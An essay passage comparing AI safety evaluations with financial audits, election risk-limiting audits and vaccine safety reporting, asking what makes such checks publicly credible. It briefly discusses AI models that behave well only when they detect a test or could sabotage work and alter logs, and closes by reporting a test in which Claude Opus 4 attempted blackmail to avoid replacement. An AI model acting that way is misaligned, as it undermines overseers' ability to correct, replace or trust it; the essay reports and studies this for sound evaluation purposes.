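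One reason is that auditors follow common standards. An investor who has never seen a working paper can look up what the auditor was supposed to do, and clean opinions from two firms mean roughly the same thing. AI evaluators have no such standards. When two of them report that they found no dangerous behavior, they may have run entirely different tests.

Auditors also face liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the auditor if the audited accounts in the offering document were materially false. To avoid liability, the auditor generally has to show that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts. Investors who never see the auditor's work can still understand that it has a reason to be careful.

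Finally, inspectors from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, can read the audit papers that the public can't. American law makes auditors of listed companies keep these papers for seven years. The inspectors' public reports don't name the companies whose audits they criticize, and the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Even so, judging by share prices, investors seem to have trusted reported profits more once the inspections began.

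Investors can also judge auditors by what happens later. A company that reports cash it doesn't have will eventually fail to pay somebody, and many decades of such failures give investors a rough idea of how often auditors miss problems. Claims about catastrophic risk from AI have no comparable record.

METR has little of this support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges added that METR had only about 35 employees. METR has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and Gyges argued that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

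Gyges wrote in September, before METR criticized Anthropic's risk report. That criticism counts against the suspicion that METR would not challenge its host, but it doesn't resolve the point about authority. When Anthropic dropped the check on its computing power, METR could report this but had no power to insist on the check. By contrast, a PCAOB inspector can demand an auditor's papers, and the board can punish a firm that refuses.

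### Secure access and cryptographic proof

An evaluator can examine secret material without taking it away. The simplest method is a locked room, or a computer under the developer's control, where the evaluator reads the documents and leaves with only the notes both sides have approved. An evaluator can test a model in a similar way on a protected machine. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the test questions, and the machine releases only the scores. If the machine works as intended, the evaluator never gets a copy of the model and the developer never sees the questions.

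Secure access would allow more people to check the same evidence. A second team could repeat METR's analysis of the redacted data, or a parliamentary committee could read the data in confidence, as Byrne has proposed. Anthropic chose METR but would not choose the committee, so agreement between the two would be more convincing than METR's conclusion alone. Members of Parliament would need expert advisers to interpret the data, though, and the public would still see only a conclusion. Election officials can let observers from rival parties watch them count paper ballots, but a developer can't show its trade secrets as openly.

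A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Suppose Ann can't tell red from green, and Ben wants to convince her that two otherwise identical balls are different colors without telling her which is red. Ann holds the balls behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ben then says whether she swapped them. They play twenty rounds. If the balls were the same color, Ben could only guess, and he would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, Ann can be almost certain that the colors differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

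Someone watching the game should be less convinced, because Ann and Ben might have planned the swaps together. Other versions of the method avoid this problem by producing a file that anyone can check with suitable software. A developer would first publish a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code that would change if anyone altered it. The developer could then publish a proof that the model with that fingerprint got a certain score on a particular test, without revealing the model. If it also proved that its public service was running a model with the same fingerprint, users would know they had the version the evaluators tested. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models.

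A proof of this kind covers only the calculation. For METR's assessment, it could show that the figure of 1.9 follows from Anthropic's hidden scores, but not that Anthropic recorded the scores correctly or that the benchmarks measure anything important. It also could not establish that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because METR reached that figure by judgment. If a model behaved well only because it recognized a test, a proof of its good score would still be valid.

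Most people could not check the proof themselves either. They would have to trust cryptographers who said that the software was sound and that the mathematical statement matched the developer's public claim. They would also have to trust the AI experts who chose the test.

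## Checks that ordinary people cannot follow

Few people could follow a cryptographic proof about an AI model, and experience with voting suggests that this matters for trust. *Intelligo ut Confido* (2024) reports a trial in which 300 people used Selene, an electronic voting system that lets voters confirm cryptographically that their vote was counted. They rated it low on trust and ease of use. Those who understood it better tended to trust it more, although this correlation can't show whether understanding caused the trust.

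Most people can look at a paper ballot and see whom the voter chose. A risk-limiting audit relies on that ability, and outsiders can watch nearly every step of it. Even so, many people find it unconvincing once they learn how few ballots the auditors check.

### An audit in Merced

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes an audit of the November 2011 election for mayor of Merced, California. The voting system had reported 2,231 votes for Stan Thurston and 2,037 for the runner-up, Bill Blake.

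The audit needed paper ballots that voters had marked or checked themselves. Officials also have to show that nobody has added, removed or altered any ballots since the vote. Lindeman and Stark warn that without this evidence, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater".

The county then prepared a manifest, which lists how many ballots it had stored and where. This gives every ballot a number. For example, if three boxes hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots, ballot 254 is the 24th in the second box. Merced had 7,120 ballots.

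The auditors also needed a record of how a machine had read each ballot. Merced's voting system could not supply one, so a graduate student, Kai Wang, wrote software that read images of all the ballots. Wang's totals differed slightly from the official ones but gave the same winner, so evidence for Wang's winner would also support the official result. Wang's readings of the ballots were posted on a website before the draw so that anyone could check that they did not change later.

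To choose the ballots, auditors usually roll ten-sided dice in public and enter the digits into a published formula that produces a list of ballot numbers. Anyone who knows the digits can run the formula and get the same list. In Merced, each of the four people present contributed two digits. The auditors fetched 198 ballots, read them by eye and compared them with Wang's readings. All matched, so the audit stopped.

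If too many ballots had not matched, the auditors would have drawn more. If auditors never find strong enough evidence for the reported winner, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result.

The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost. Merced used 10%. The limit applies only if the reported result was wrong, so it does not mean there was a 10% chance that the wrong candidate became mayor. The audit can't overturn a correct result, since only a full hand count can change the outcome.

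### Why 63 ballots can be enough

The size of the sample depends on the *diluted margin*, m, which is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. Lindeman and Stark give a rule for a 10% risk limit. If the auditors find no errors, they can stop after 4.8/m ballots. The 4.8 comes from a more general formula for the number of ballots, n, at any risk limit α:

n ≥ −2γ ln(α) / m

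Here γ is 1.03905, a constant that makes the sample slightly larger so that a few errors have less effect. At a 5% risk limit, the numerator is about 6.2. A 10-point margin therefore requires 63 ballots and a 1-point margin requires 623, whether ten thousand people voted or ten million.

The number of ballots to check doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, because a wrong result requires a certain *share* of ballots to be wrong. Suppose the machines report a 10-point lead for a candidate who really lost. Each misread ballot can add at most two votes to the lead, by giving that candidate a vote that belonged to the opponent, so at least 5% of all ballots must be wrong. Each random draw then has at least a 1 in 20 chance of hitting a wrong ballot, and the chance of drawing 63 ballots without hitting one is at most about 4% (0.95^63).

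Errors that exaggerate the winner's margin make the sample larger. If a voter marked two candidates and the machine recorded a vote for the winner, the margin is exaggerated by one vote, and the auditors must examine another 1.4/m ballots, or 14 in a 10-point race. In the same race, a vote switched from the loser to the winner adds about 70 ballots. Lindeman and Stark say such a switch may mean something is badly wrong, because a working machine should almost never make one.

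If there is no record of how the machine read each ballot, auditors can use *ballot polling*, in which they draw ballots until the reported winner's lead in the sample is convincing. This takes much longer in a close race. The table assumes two candidates and a valid vote on every ballot.

| Winner's lead | Comparison audit, 10% risk limit, no errors | Comparison audit, 5% risk limit, no errors | Ballot polling, 10% risk limit, expected number |
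|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | 32 | 120 |
| 10 points | 48 | 63 | 480 |
| 4 points | 120 | 156 | 3,860 |

These methods can save a lot of work. Stark (2023) calculated that a newer kind of comparison audit could have confirmed California's 2020 presidential result, at a 5% risk limit, with about 70 ballots. An audit that recounted whole batches would have needed about 26,700.

### When the sample looks too small

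In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) pointed out that an audit with a 1% risk limit might have needed only 166 of the 15.6 million ballots cast in Kenya's presidential election of August 2017. They suspected that such small samples might put voters off.

Researchers surveyed 105 American residents online and described an invented election with about 3 million voters and a lead of up to 20 points. They explained that officials would check a sample of ballots by hand, and asked whether this would strengthen confidence in the result. About 70% said "maybe yes" or "definitely yes". The researchers then gave the number of ballots in the sample, which ranged from 51 to 2,372 depending on the margin, and said the auditors were 99% certain of the outcome. When they repeated the question, only 44% gave a positive answer. Negative answers rose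 from 17% to 45%, and a third of all participants switched from positive to negative.

The study had no control group that answered twice without seeing the number, so some of the change could have come from being asked twice or from the claim of 99% certainty. But nearly all of the 47 people who ended up negative said this was because the sample was too small, so the number is the most likely cause. The participants were also younger and better educated than the general public.

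The description participants read was wrong to equate a 1% risk limit with 99% certainty that the outcome is correct. The limit means that a wrong outcome would have had at most a 1% chance of getting through the audit. How certain a person should be also depends on how likely they thought the outcome was beforehand and on whether they trust the people running the audit. A few participants said they did not believe the 99%, and they were entitled to doubt it, though their reasons may have been different.

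Before seeing the formula's number, participants had estimated how many ballots the audit should examine. Their median answer was 6.9% of the total, roughly 200,000 ballots. Only 5 of the 83 who gave a usable answer chose a number as low as the formula's, and 12 wanted a full recount.

People seem to judge a sample by the percentage it covers, which can mislead them in either direction. The Merced audit needed at least 178 ballots, so a one percent sample of 71 would have been too small, even though it sounds more convincing than 166 out of 15.6 million.

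Other doubts were better founded. Some participants worried that officials would draw the sample carelessly or dishonestly, and a few worried, without being prompted, about whether the paper would be kept safe. The formula can't rule out either problem.

In the earlier model of honest and dishonest verifiers, those concerns matter more than sample size. A 5% risk limit means a false pass rate of at most 5%. Someone who starts out 30% sure of the result and fully trusts the officials should be about 90% sure after a successful audit. Someone who starts out equally unsure but gives the officials a 60% chance of being honest should reach only 50%. Reducing the risk limit to 1%, which takes 96 ballots instead of 63 in a 10-point race, would bring that person to 51%. Watching the dice and the ballots, or sending a friend to watch, could raise that person's confidence much more.

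Dalela and colleagues suggest auditing more ballots than the statistics require, or splitting a national audit into many local ones, which increases the total number of ballots checked. The extra ballots would add little statistical assurance, but checking them could still be sensible because a few participants took the small sample as a sign that officials weren't making a serious effort. Someone who reasons that way may take a larger sample as a sign of honesty.

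### What voters responded to in experiments

A research review published by the MIT Election Lab in 2023 found no consistent evidence that audits of the vote count raise public confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged, though election officials often assume that audits reassure the public.

*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 2,000 Americans. In the first, everyone read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged, which had no detectable effect on their confidence. Others read, in addition, that the audit had found a difference of 0.02% or 1% in the vote count. They were slightly more confident than the control group that the right candidate had won, but no more confident that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters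 intended. The evidence is mixed, since an older experiment by Traugott and Conrad (2012) found that news of an audit did increase trust.

In the second experiment, a conjoint experiment, respondents compared two counties whose audits differed at random in six ways, and chose the county whose result they considered more reliable. Public release of the audit results made the largest difference, and people tended to choose counties that posted them. They also favored audits of 10% of the ballots over audits of 1%. The number of miscounted ballots had no consistent effect, and respondents were no more likely to choose a county whose audit found no errors than one whose audit found ten.

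On average, respondents preferred an outside contractor to state or local officials. Republicans and independents liked contractors, but Democrats trusted them less, perhaps because of partisan reviews of the 2020 vote in Arizona and Wisconsin.

Asking people to choose between two counties shows which audit features they prefer, but not how much more a real skeptic would believe an audit with those features. Even the smallest audit in the experiment, 1% of the ballots, would be far larger than most statewide risk-limiting audits. *Trust in the Count*, the version by Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues due to appear in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, keeps the main conclusion that how officials conduct an audit matters more than what it finds.

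A larger study from 2024 supports the same conclusion. According to The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, researchers randomly assigned more than 6,000 Americans to see either a visual summary of a real local audit or, as a control, a visual about recycling. The summaries explained the audit process, gave its results, or did both, and all of them raised confidence in that place's elections. The one that broke the process into easy steps raised it most, and the one that focused on results raised it least. Independents responded more than Democrats or Republicans.

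The added confidence did not spread to elections in people's own area, state or country. *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust* (Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for general messages about election security in one Arizona county. Three researchers worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent confirmation. The Elections Group, which offers election officials templates of the summaries, announced its results as initial findings and gave no effect sizes.

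In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) showed some Florida voters an interactive online dashboard with audit results and ballot images from Leon County. Others saw an audit report from their own county, and a control group saw neither. The study included two surveys with 2,439 respondents in total. The researchers concluded that seeing an audit can increase confidence, that its format matters, and that interactive formats show promise. They plan to repeat the study in other states.

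These experiments suggest that people respond more to an audit they can see than to being told that one took place. Verified Voting, which promotes election audits, reports in *Bridging the knowledge gap* that voters know little or nothing about how election systems work but broadly support risk-limiting audits once they hear about them. Most participants in the study by Dalela and colleagues also supported these audits until they heard how many ballots would be checked.

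All of this evidence comes from elections. If people react to AI evaluations the same way, a well-explained evaluation of one model may do little to convince them that the next model, or a rival company's model, is safe.

### Public evidence

Computer scientists who study voting don't think testing the machines beforehand is enough. Appel and Stark (2020) expect 100 to 1,000 bugs per million lines of voting machine software. Some machines run Windows 7, which has about fifty million lines, so it alone could contain 5,000 to 50,000 bugs. An attacker could exploit only a small portion of them, but one might be enough.

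In *Evidence-Based Elections*, Stark and Wagner (2012) proposed that officials produce convincing evidence after each election that the reported winner really won, instead of certifying equipment and asking the public to trust it. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) quotes their summary, "Evidence = auditability + auditing". Paper ballots make an election auditable, but they provide little evidence until someone examines them.

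Their proposal has three parts. The voting system must be *software-independent*, meaning that an undetected error or change in the software can't cause an undetectable error in the outcome. Paper ballots are one way to achieve this. Officials then do a compliance audit to establish that the ballots are complete and intact, and after that a risk-limiting audit of the count. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) points out that without software independence, nobody can be more confident in the result than in the software and its installation.

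Evidence of this kind is *public* when outsiders, including opponents, can use it to check the conclusion themselves. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023) lists voters, observers and candidates among the people who should be able to do this. Most voters will never attend an audit, but the losing party has a strong reason to look for mistakes. If its own observers find none, its supporters have a better reason to accept defeat than an official's assurance would give them.

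Officials can give the public evidence without revealing everything. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) examines how an election can convince the public while keeping each person's vote secret. Paper ballots do this fairly simply, because an observer can see what is on a ballot without knowing who cast it.

American election audits often fall short of this ideal. Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) note in *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* that states and counties conduct and report their audits very differently, and that nobody compiles the results in one place. If voters value public release most, these audits reassure them less than they could.

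### The German voting machines

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a stricter standard in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*. The case concerned the 2005 parliamentary election, in which about two million people voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only in electronic memory and printed a total at the end of the day.

A federal technical institute examined sample machines, and the Interior Ministry approved each type. But the ministry refused to show members of the public the test reports or the documents Nedap had supplied, because they contained company secrets. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that a person with a little technical knowledge and brief training could swap a machine's software in under five minutes.

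The court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and "without special expert knowledge". Voters could not do this with the Nedap machines, because a printed total would look the same whether or not the software had counted correctly. Official testing could not make up for this. The court thought that publishing the test reports or even the source code would do little to help, because only specialists could assess them and the tests took place long before anyone voted.

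The court let the 2005 result stand and did not ban voting machines. It said a machine could be acceptable if it also produced a paper record that the voter could inspect and others could count later. In practice, the decision ended Germany's recent use of electronic voting, according to NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*.

A risk-limiting audit may not meet this standard. A citizen needs no training to watch dice or read a ballot, but does need some grasp of probability to accept that 63 ballots are enough. Lindeman and Stark say anyone can do the calculations with pencil and paper, but they admit the mathematics behind them might be daunting. A public hand count of every ballot avoids this difficulty, but Dalela and colleagues consider a full manual count impossible in the United States because a single ballot usually contains many contests.

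The standard can also rule out a more accurate method because too few people understand it. The court accepted this drawback for elections because they are the source of parliament's authority, and it held that a quick result did not justify giving up public checking.

### What an AI evaluation could borrow

Most AI evaluations resemble the Nedap approvals more than the Merced audit. Specialists test a sample of the product before release, and some of their evidence is withheld from the public to protect company secrets. By the German court's reasoning, publishing more technical reports would not let ordinary citizens follow the checks.

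Evaluators could still copy some steps from election audits, such as announcing a pass mark before testing. Anyone could then compare the result with that mark. A pass mark would have helped readers of the AI Security Institute's sabotage study interpret a rate of 7%.

They could also choose their tests at random. Suppose an evaluator writes 10,000 scenarios and publishes a digital fingerprint of the list, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Critics of the developer each contribute a few digits, as the four people did in Merced, and a public formula uses them to pick 300 scenarios. The evaluator runs those 300 and publishes them all, with full transcripts of what the model did. The evaluator would have to retire the published scenarios, but the other 9,700 would stay secret.

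An ordinary reader could then confirm that the evaluator had not picked easy scenarios from the list or hidden bad results. The reader could also judge the model's conduct in some transcripts. A reader needs no expertise to see that an AI agent deleted a file its user had told it to keep. Subtle sabotage of a machine-learning experiment would be much harder to spot, and some transcripts would be too dangerous to publish.

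Using dice to draw a sample from the 10,000 scenarios would not show that the scenarios covered the right dangers. If none of them involved deception, even a fair sample would leave it out.

### No paper ballot for safety

A paper ballot has three properties that are hard to reproduce in an AI evaluation. The voter has checked it, its marks are fixed before auditors draw a random sample, and it belongs to a finite pile that people could count in full to settle the result. A model's behavior in a test doesn't exist until the test begins, and it may change if the model detects the test. There is also no complete set of the situations the model will meet after release.

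The nearest equivalent is probably a developer's record of what its AI agents have done. A company with logs of a million work sessions from the past month could publish a fingerprint of the logs, then let outsiders draw sessions at random. The agents would have finished the sessions before anyone knew which ones would be drawn. If 300 randomly drawn sessions contained no sabotage, that would be good evidence against a sabotage rate of 1% or more, just as a clean run through 297 test scenarios would be.

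Sampling works well in elections because a wrong result usually requires thousands of wrong ballots, but a single act by an AI agent might do serious damage. To have a 95% chance of finding one bad session in a million, auditors would have to check 950,000 sessions. This is like auditing an election decided by one vote, which requires a full count. People could not read that many sessions, so they would have to use another AI system to search them, and the check would again depend on software.

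The logs are also weaker evidence than ballots. Voters can check their ballots before casting them, but the developer's own software writes the logs, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they are complete. An agent capable of serious sabotage might also be able to alter them. Even perfect logs would show only what a model did, whereas many safety evaluations test what it could do if someone tried to misuse it.

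The German court's ruling applied only to elections, and people take medicines and board aircraft without being able to check them. These are fair reasons not to make checking by ordinary citizens a legal requirement for AI. But people who rely on aircraft engineers can point to decades of mostly safe flights, and the most capable AI models have no such record. When critics doubt the experts as well as the company, further expert testing gives them little they can use. Evaluators might do better to let those critics nominate some of the experts, much as a losing party sends its own observers to a count.

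## What happens when raw safety reports and bad news are published

Publishing safety evidence lets critics see the bad news in it. Since 1990, the US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) has collected reports of health problems that followed a vaccination, and anyone can now search them online. The system has helped doctors find real dangers within months, but it has also given opponents of vaccination a government database with many reports of deaths to quote.

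### A database anyone can add to

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs VAERS jointly with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers can all file a report, even if they are unsure whether the vaccine caused the problem, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. Doctors and manufacturers are legally required to report certain events. *What VAERS Can and Can't Do*, a guide from FactCheck.org, says that nobody vets reports before they enter the database. In the early 2000s, James Laidler, an anesthesiologist, reported turning into the Hulk after a flu vaccine. The report stayed in the database until someone from VAERS contacted Laidler, who agreed to have it deleted.

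Obvious hoaxes make up less than 1% of reports. Coincidence is a much bigger problem. If 10 million people were injected with harmless salt water, some would die in the following week, as in any other week. The table uses rounded death rates close to American ones.

| Group of 10 million people | Deaths per 100,000 people a year | Deaths expected in any one week |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 20 | 38 |
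| Adults of all ages | 1,200 | 2,300 |
| People aged 65 and over | 4,000 | 7,700 |

Even if relatives and doctors reported only one in a hundred of these deaths, a harmless vaccine given to 10 million older people would generate 77 death reports in a week. COVID-19 vaccination began with the old and the sick, and the rules required doctors to report any serious event that followed it, so VAERS was bound to receive many death reports.

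### From a report to a warning

Analysts at the two agencies look for patterns that coincidence would not produce. They check whether a condition turns up more often in reports about one vaccine than in reports about others. If they know how many doses people have received, they can also compare the reported cases with the number they would expect without the vaccine. Suppose a condition strikes one person in a million each week. Among 10 million newly vaccinated people, analysts would expect about 10 cases in the first week, so 40 reports would stand out.

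That would still not prove that the vaccine was the cause, since publicity might have led doctors to report cases they would normally ignore. Researchers therefore turn to other data, such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collection of electronic health records that shows who received which vaccine and when. They can use it to compare vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people, without relying on anyone choosing to file a report. These comparisons fail to confirm most suspicious patterns, according to Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician who oversaw VAERS at the FDA from 1993 to 2004.

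RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, caused a type of bowel blockage in some babies. By June 1999, nine months after the vaccine's approval, VAERS had received ten reports of the blockage. CDC suspended the vaccine the next month, other studies confirmed the danger, and the manufacturer recalled the vaccine. A later study estimated that VAERS had received reports of only 47% of the cases, but this incomplete record was enough to start the investigation.

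Outsiders who use the same reports often lack the figures needed to interpret them. An anti-vaccination group, the National Vaccine Information Center, once publicized "hot lots", the batches of vaccine with the most reports. A batch of 100,000 doses will produce more reports than a batch of 3,000, but manufacturers keep batch sizes confidential, so the public could not adjust for them. The group built a search tool for VAERS data in 2003, three years before the government offered one.

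### Seven deaths and ten million doses

In *Can the vaccine adverse event reporting system be used to increase vaccine acceptance*, Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues (2016) tested whether VAERS could reassure people. They thought readers would see that there were few serious reports and that the link to the vaccine was often weak, and would trust CDC more for disclosing the reports.

All 1,259 participants read the CDC's standard two-page information statement about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. One randomly chosen group read nothing else. A second group also read an explanation of VAERS and a summary of the serious events reported in 2013, which included 24 disabilities and 7 deaths in about 10 million vaccinations. A third group read all of that and then the detailed report of each event.

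Compared with the standard statement alone, the summary slightly raised trust in the CDC and acceptance of the vaccine, while the detailed reports lowered both. In the Communication Initiative's *Can the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Be Used to Increase Vaccine Acceptance*, 73% of people would have a 12-year-old vaccinated after the standard statement, compared with 78% after the summary and 61% after the detailed reports. With roughly 420 people in each group, the 5-point gain on this single question could be due to chance, but the 12-point drop is very unlikely to be.

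Among people who read the detailed reports, the most common answer, given by 40.5%, was that the vaccine had caused none of the seven deaths. Only 2.2% blamed it for all seven. In a press statement reprinted in Infection Control Today's *Reported Data on Vaccines May Not Build Public Trust or Adherence* (2016), Scherer concluded that stories of harm can influence people who don't fully believe them.

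The researchers considered three explanations. The effect did not depend on readers' earlier views of vaccines, as it should have if they had found in the reports whatever they already believed. Vivid descriptions might have made the harm easier to imagine, or the medical jargon might have left readers less certain and so more cautious. The experiment could not separate the last two explanations.

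Based on the figures in the table above, about 38 adolescents would die by coincidence in the week after 10 million doses, so seven reported deaths are no sign of danger. They do not prove safety either, because nobody knows how many deaths went unreported. The summary gave readers the number of doses but not the expected number of coincidental deaths, which analysts compare with the number reported.

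### Would another name help?

Many people misunderstand what the database contains. In August 2022 the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a representative sample of American adults whether anyone had confirmed that COVID-19 vaccines caused the deaths in VAERS. 27% correctly said no, 10% said yes and 63% were not sure (*Confusion Over VAERS*, 2023). Professionals can misread it too. Healio's *Access to detailed VAERS reports reduces vaccine acceptance* (2016), a news story for doctors about the Scherer experiment, described the 24 reported disabilities as "vaccine-related".

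The Annenberg Public Policy Center partly blames the name of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for public misunderstanding of it. To scientists, an "adverse event" is anything bad that happens after a vaccination, but most people take it to mean harm done by the vaccine. In 2023 the center suggested renaming the system "Vaccination Safety Monitor" or "Vaccination Safety Watch". Three Pennsylvania scholars, including the center's director, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, later settled on "Vaccine Safety Sentinel" in an article in a leading medical journal, which the center summarized in *Improving Public Understanding of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. They also want the agencies that run the system to attach summaries to the raw data.

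A new name might help the 73% who did not know what the reports were. It would probably do less to reduce the effect Scherer and colleagues found, which appeared among people who mostly doubted that the vaccine had killed anyone.

Denmark had a similar experience on a national scale. When the country introduced the HPV vaccine, more than 80% of girls were fully vaccinated, according to *Vaccination against HPV*. From 2013 the media carried personal stories of girls who had fallen ill after vaccination, and in 2015 national television broadcast a documentary suggesting the vaccine was responsible. Vaccination rates fell steeply, although no evidence had shown the vaccine to be unsafe. Health professionals restated the facts about its safety, but this did not bring the rates back up.

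### Openness that costs acceptance and gains trust

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read specific messages that disclosed either favorable or unfavorable features.

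Specific bad news about a vaccine made people less willing to be vaccinated but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argued that hesitancy after honest disclosure is "reason-based", so officials can still talk to hesitant people about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, which is harder with people who suspect a cover-up.

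This pattern fits the earlier model of honest and dishonest verifiers, in which an unfavorable report lowers belief in the product and raises trust in whoever issued it. The Scherer experiment does not fit, because the detailed reports lowered trust in the CDC as well as belief in the vaccine.

Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Petersen and colleagues compared openness with vagueness, while Scherer and colleagues compared it with a standard CDC statement that already described the vaccine's risks, so there was less trust to gain. The kind of bad news also differed. An authority that says its vaccine has a drawback is admitting something against its own interest, which is a reason to think it honest. Seven raw death reports, with no explanation of each case from the authority, seem to conflict with its assurance that the vaccine is safe and can look like a reason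 to doubt its judgment. Neither experiment tested these explanations directly.

Bad news from an authority doesn't always earn trust, and it can be as misleading as good news. In November 2025 the CDC, under political leaders critical of vaccines, changed its position to emphasize that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out, although the scientific consensus is that there is none. A survey of nearly 3,000 Americans found that the new wording encouraged vaccine hesitancy and mistrust, according to a press release from the German research institute BNITM.

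### Two vaccine pauses

Experiments last a few minutes, but in 2021 regulators gave whole countries bad news about vaccines already in use. On 13 April, after six VAERS reports of a rare disorder that combines blood clots with low platelets, the CDC and FDA paused the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. They lifted the pause ten days later. By May 2023, investigators had attributed nine deaths to the disorder caused by the vaccine.

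Confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell after the U.S. paused its use. In *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?*, Jacobson (2021) reports a YouGov poll in which 52% of people interviewed before the pause was announced considered the vaccine safe, compared with 37% of those interviewed afterward. Views of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines hardly changed. In another poll, 88% of those who knew about the pause called it responsible. People can apparently think less of a product and still approve of the officials who paused its use.

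Several teams looked for wider damage from the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations and found little. Hsieh, Rak and colleagues' *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (2022) detected no change in the national trend in hesitancy, though people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use on COVID-19 vaccination intent* also found no increase in hesitancy, even among people interviewed both before and after the pause.

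Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, found that hesitancy among unvaccinated Americans was already rising by 0.7 points a day before the pause, rose by 0.4 points a day during it, and then leveled off. These figures are hard to interpret because willing people were getting vaccinated and leaving the group, which would raise the hesitant share of the rest even if nobody changed their mind.

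Respondents to the second survey read about the pause and then reported how it affected their trust in the system that monitors vaccine safety. About 34% said it raised their trust and 40% said it made no difference, which leaves about 26% whose trust fell. But the answers depended heavily on what people already thought of the CDC.

| Effect of the pause on trust in safety monitoring | People who trusted CDC | People who did not trust CDC |
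|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Lowered it | 13.3% | 51.6% |

People were reporting their own reactions, and some may have used the question to express an opinion they already held. That could explain why 43% of the unvaccinated said the news made them less willing to get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, even though polls taken before and after the pause showed no similar fall in those vaccines' reputations.

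### What Europe did with AstraZeneca

A month earlier, most European governments had suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over similar clots. Smith (2021), in *Europeans now see AstraZeneca vaccine as unsafe, following blood clots scare*, reported that in about three weeks the share of Germans who thought it safe fell from 43% to 32%, of Italians from 54% to 36%, and of Spaniards from 59% to 38%. In Britain, which did not suspend the vaccine, the share fell only from 81% to 77%. Views of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines again held steady.

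Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with 9 that did not, and found no significant difference in how many people actually got vaccinated afterward, with AstraZeneca or with any vaccine. Their method could miss a loss of confidence that crossed borders, because people in the other nine countries heard the same news. Doses were also scarce that spring, so when one person refused an appointment, someone else could usually take it.

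The polls and the vaccination counts are therefore compatible, and both are consistent with the Dutch surveys in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public’s vaccination intentions and trust* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022). Intentions to get vaccinated in general did not change, but trust in the government's campaign fell by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and people were much less willing to take AstraZeneca than COVID-19 vaccines in general.

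A clear verdict at the end of a pause may limit the damage. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency announced that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and 15 governments brought it back within hours. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) compared people in and around Luxembourg who answered a survey just before the announcement with others who answered just after. It estimated that willingness to be vaccinated rose by almost 50 percentage points. But the main estimate rests on only about 130 people, and the true rise could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20 points to more than 80. The study also can't separate the effect of the announcement from that of the governments' decisions, which came at the same time.

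The two vaccines that regulators paused did carry a rare and sometimes fatal risk, and on the whole the public lowered its opinion of those two but not of the others. Most of the lasting harm to trust seems to have been among people who had little trust to begin with.

### Alarming passages in system cards

AI developers publish bad news about their own models in system cards. In May 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails showing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail or accepting replacement. In one version, it attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, and news outlets around the world reported the result.

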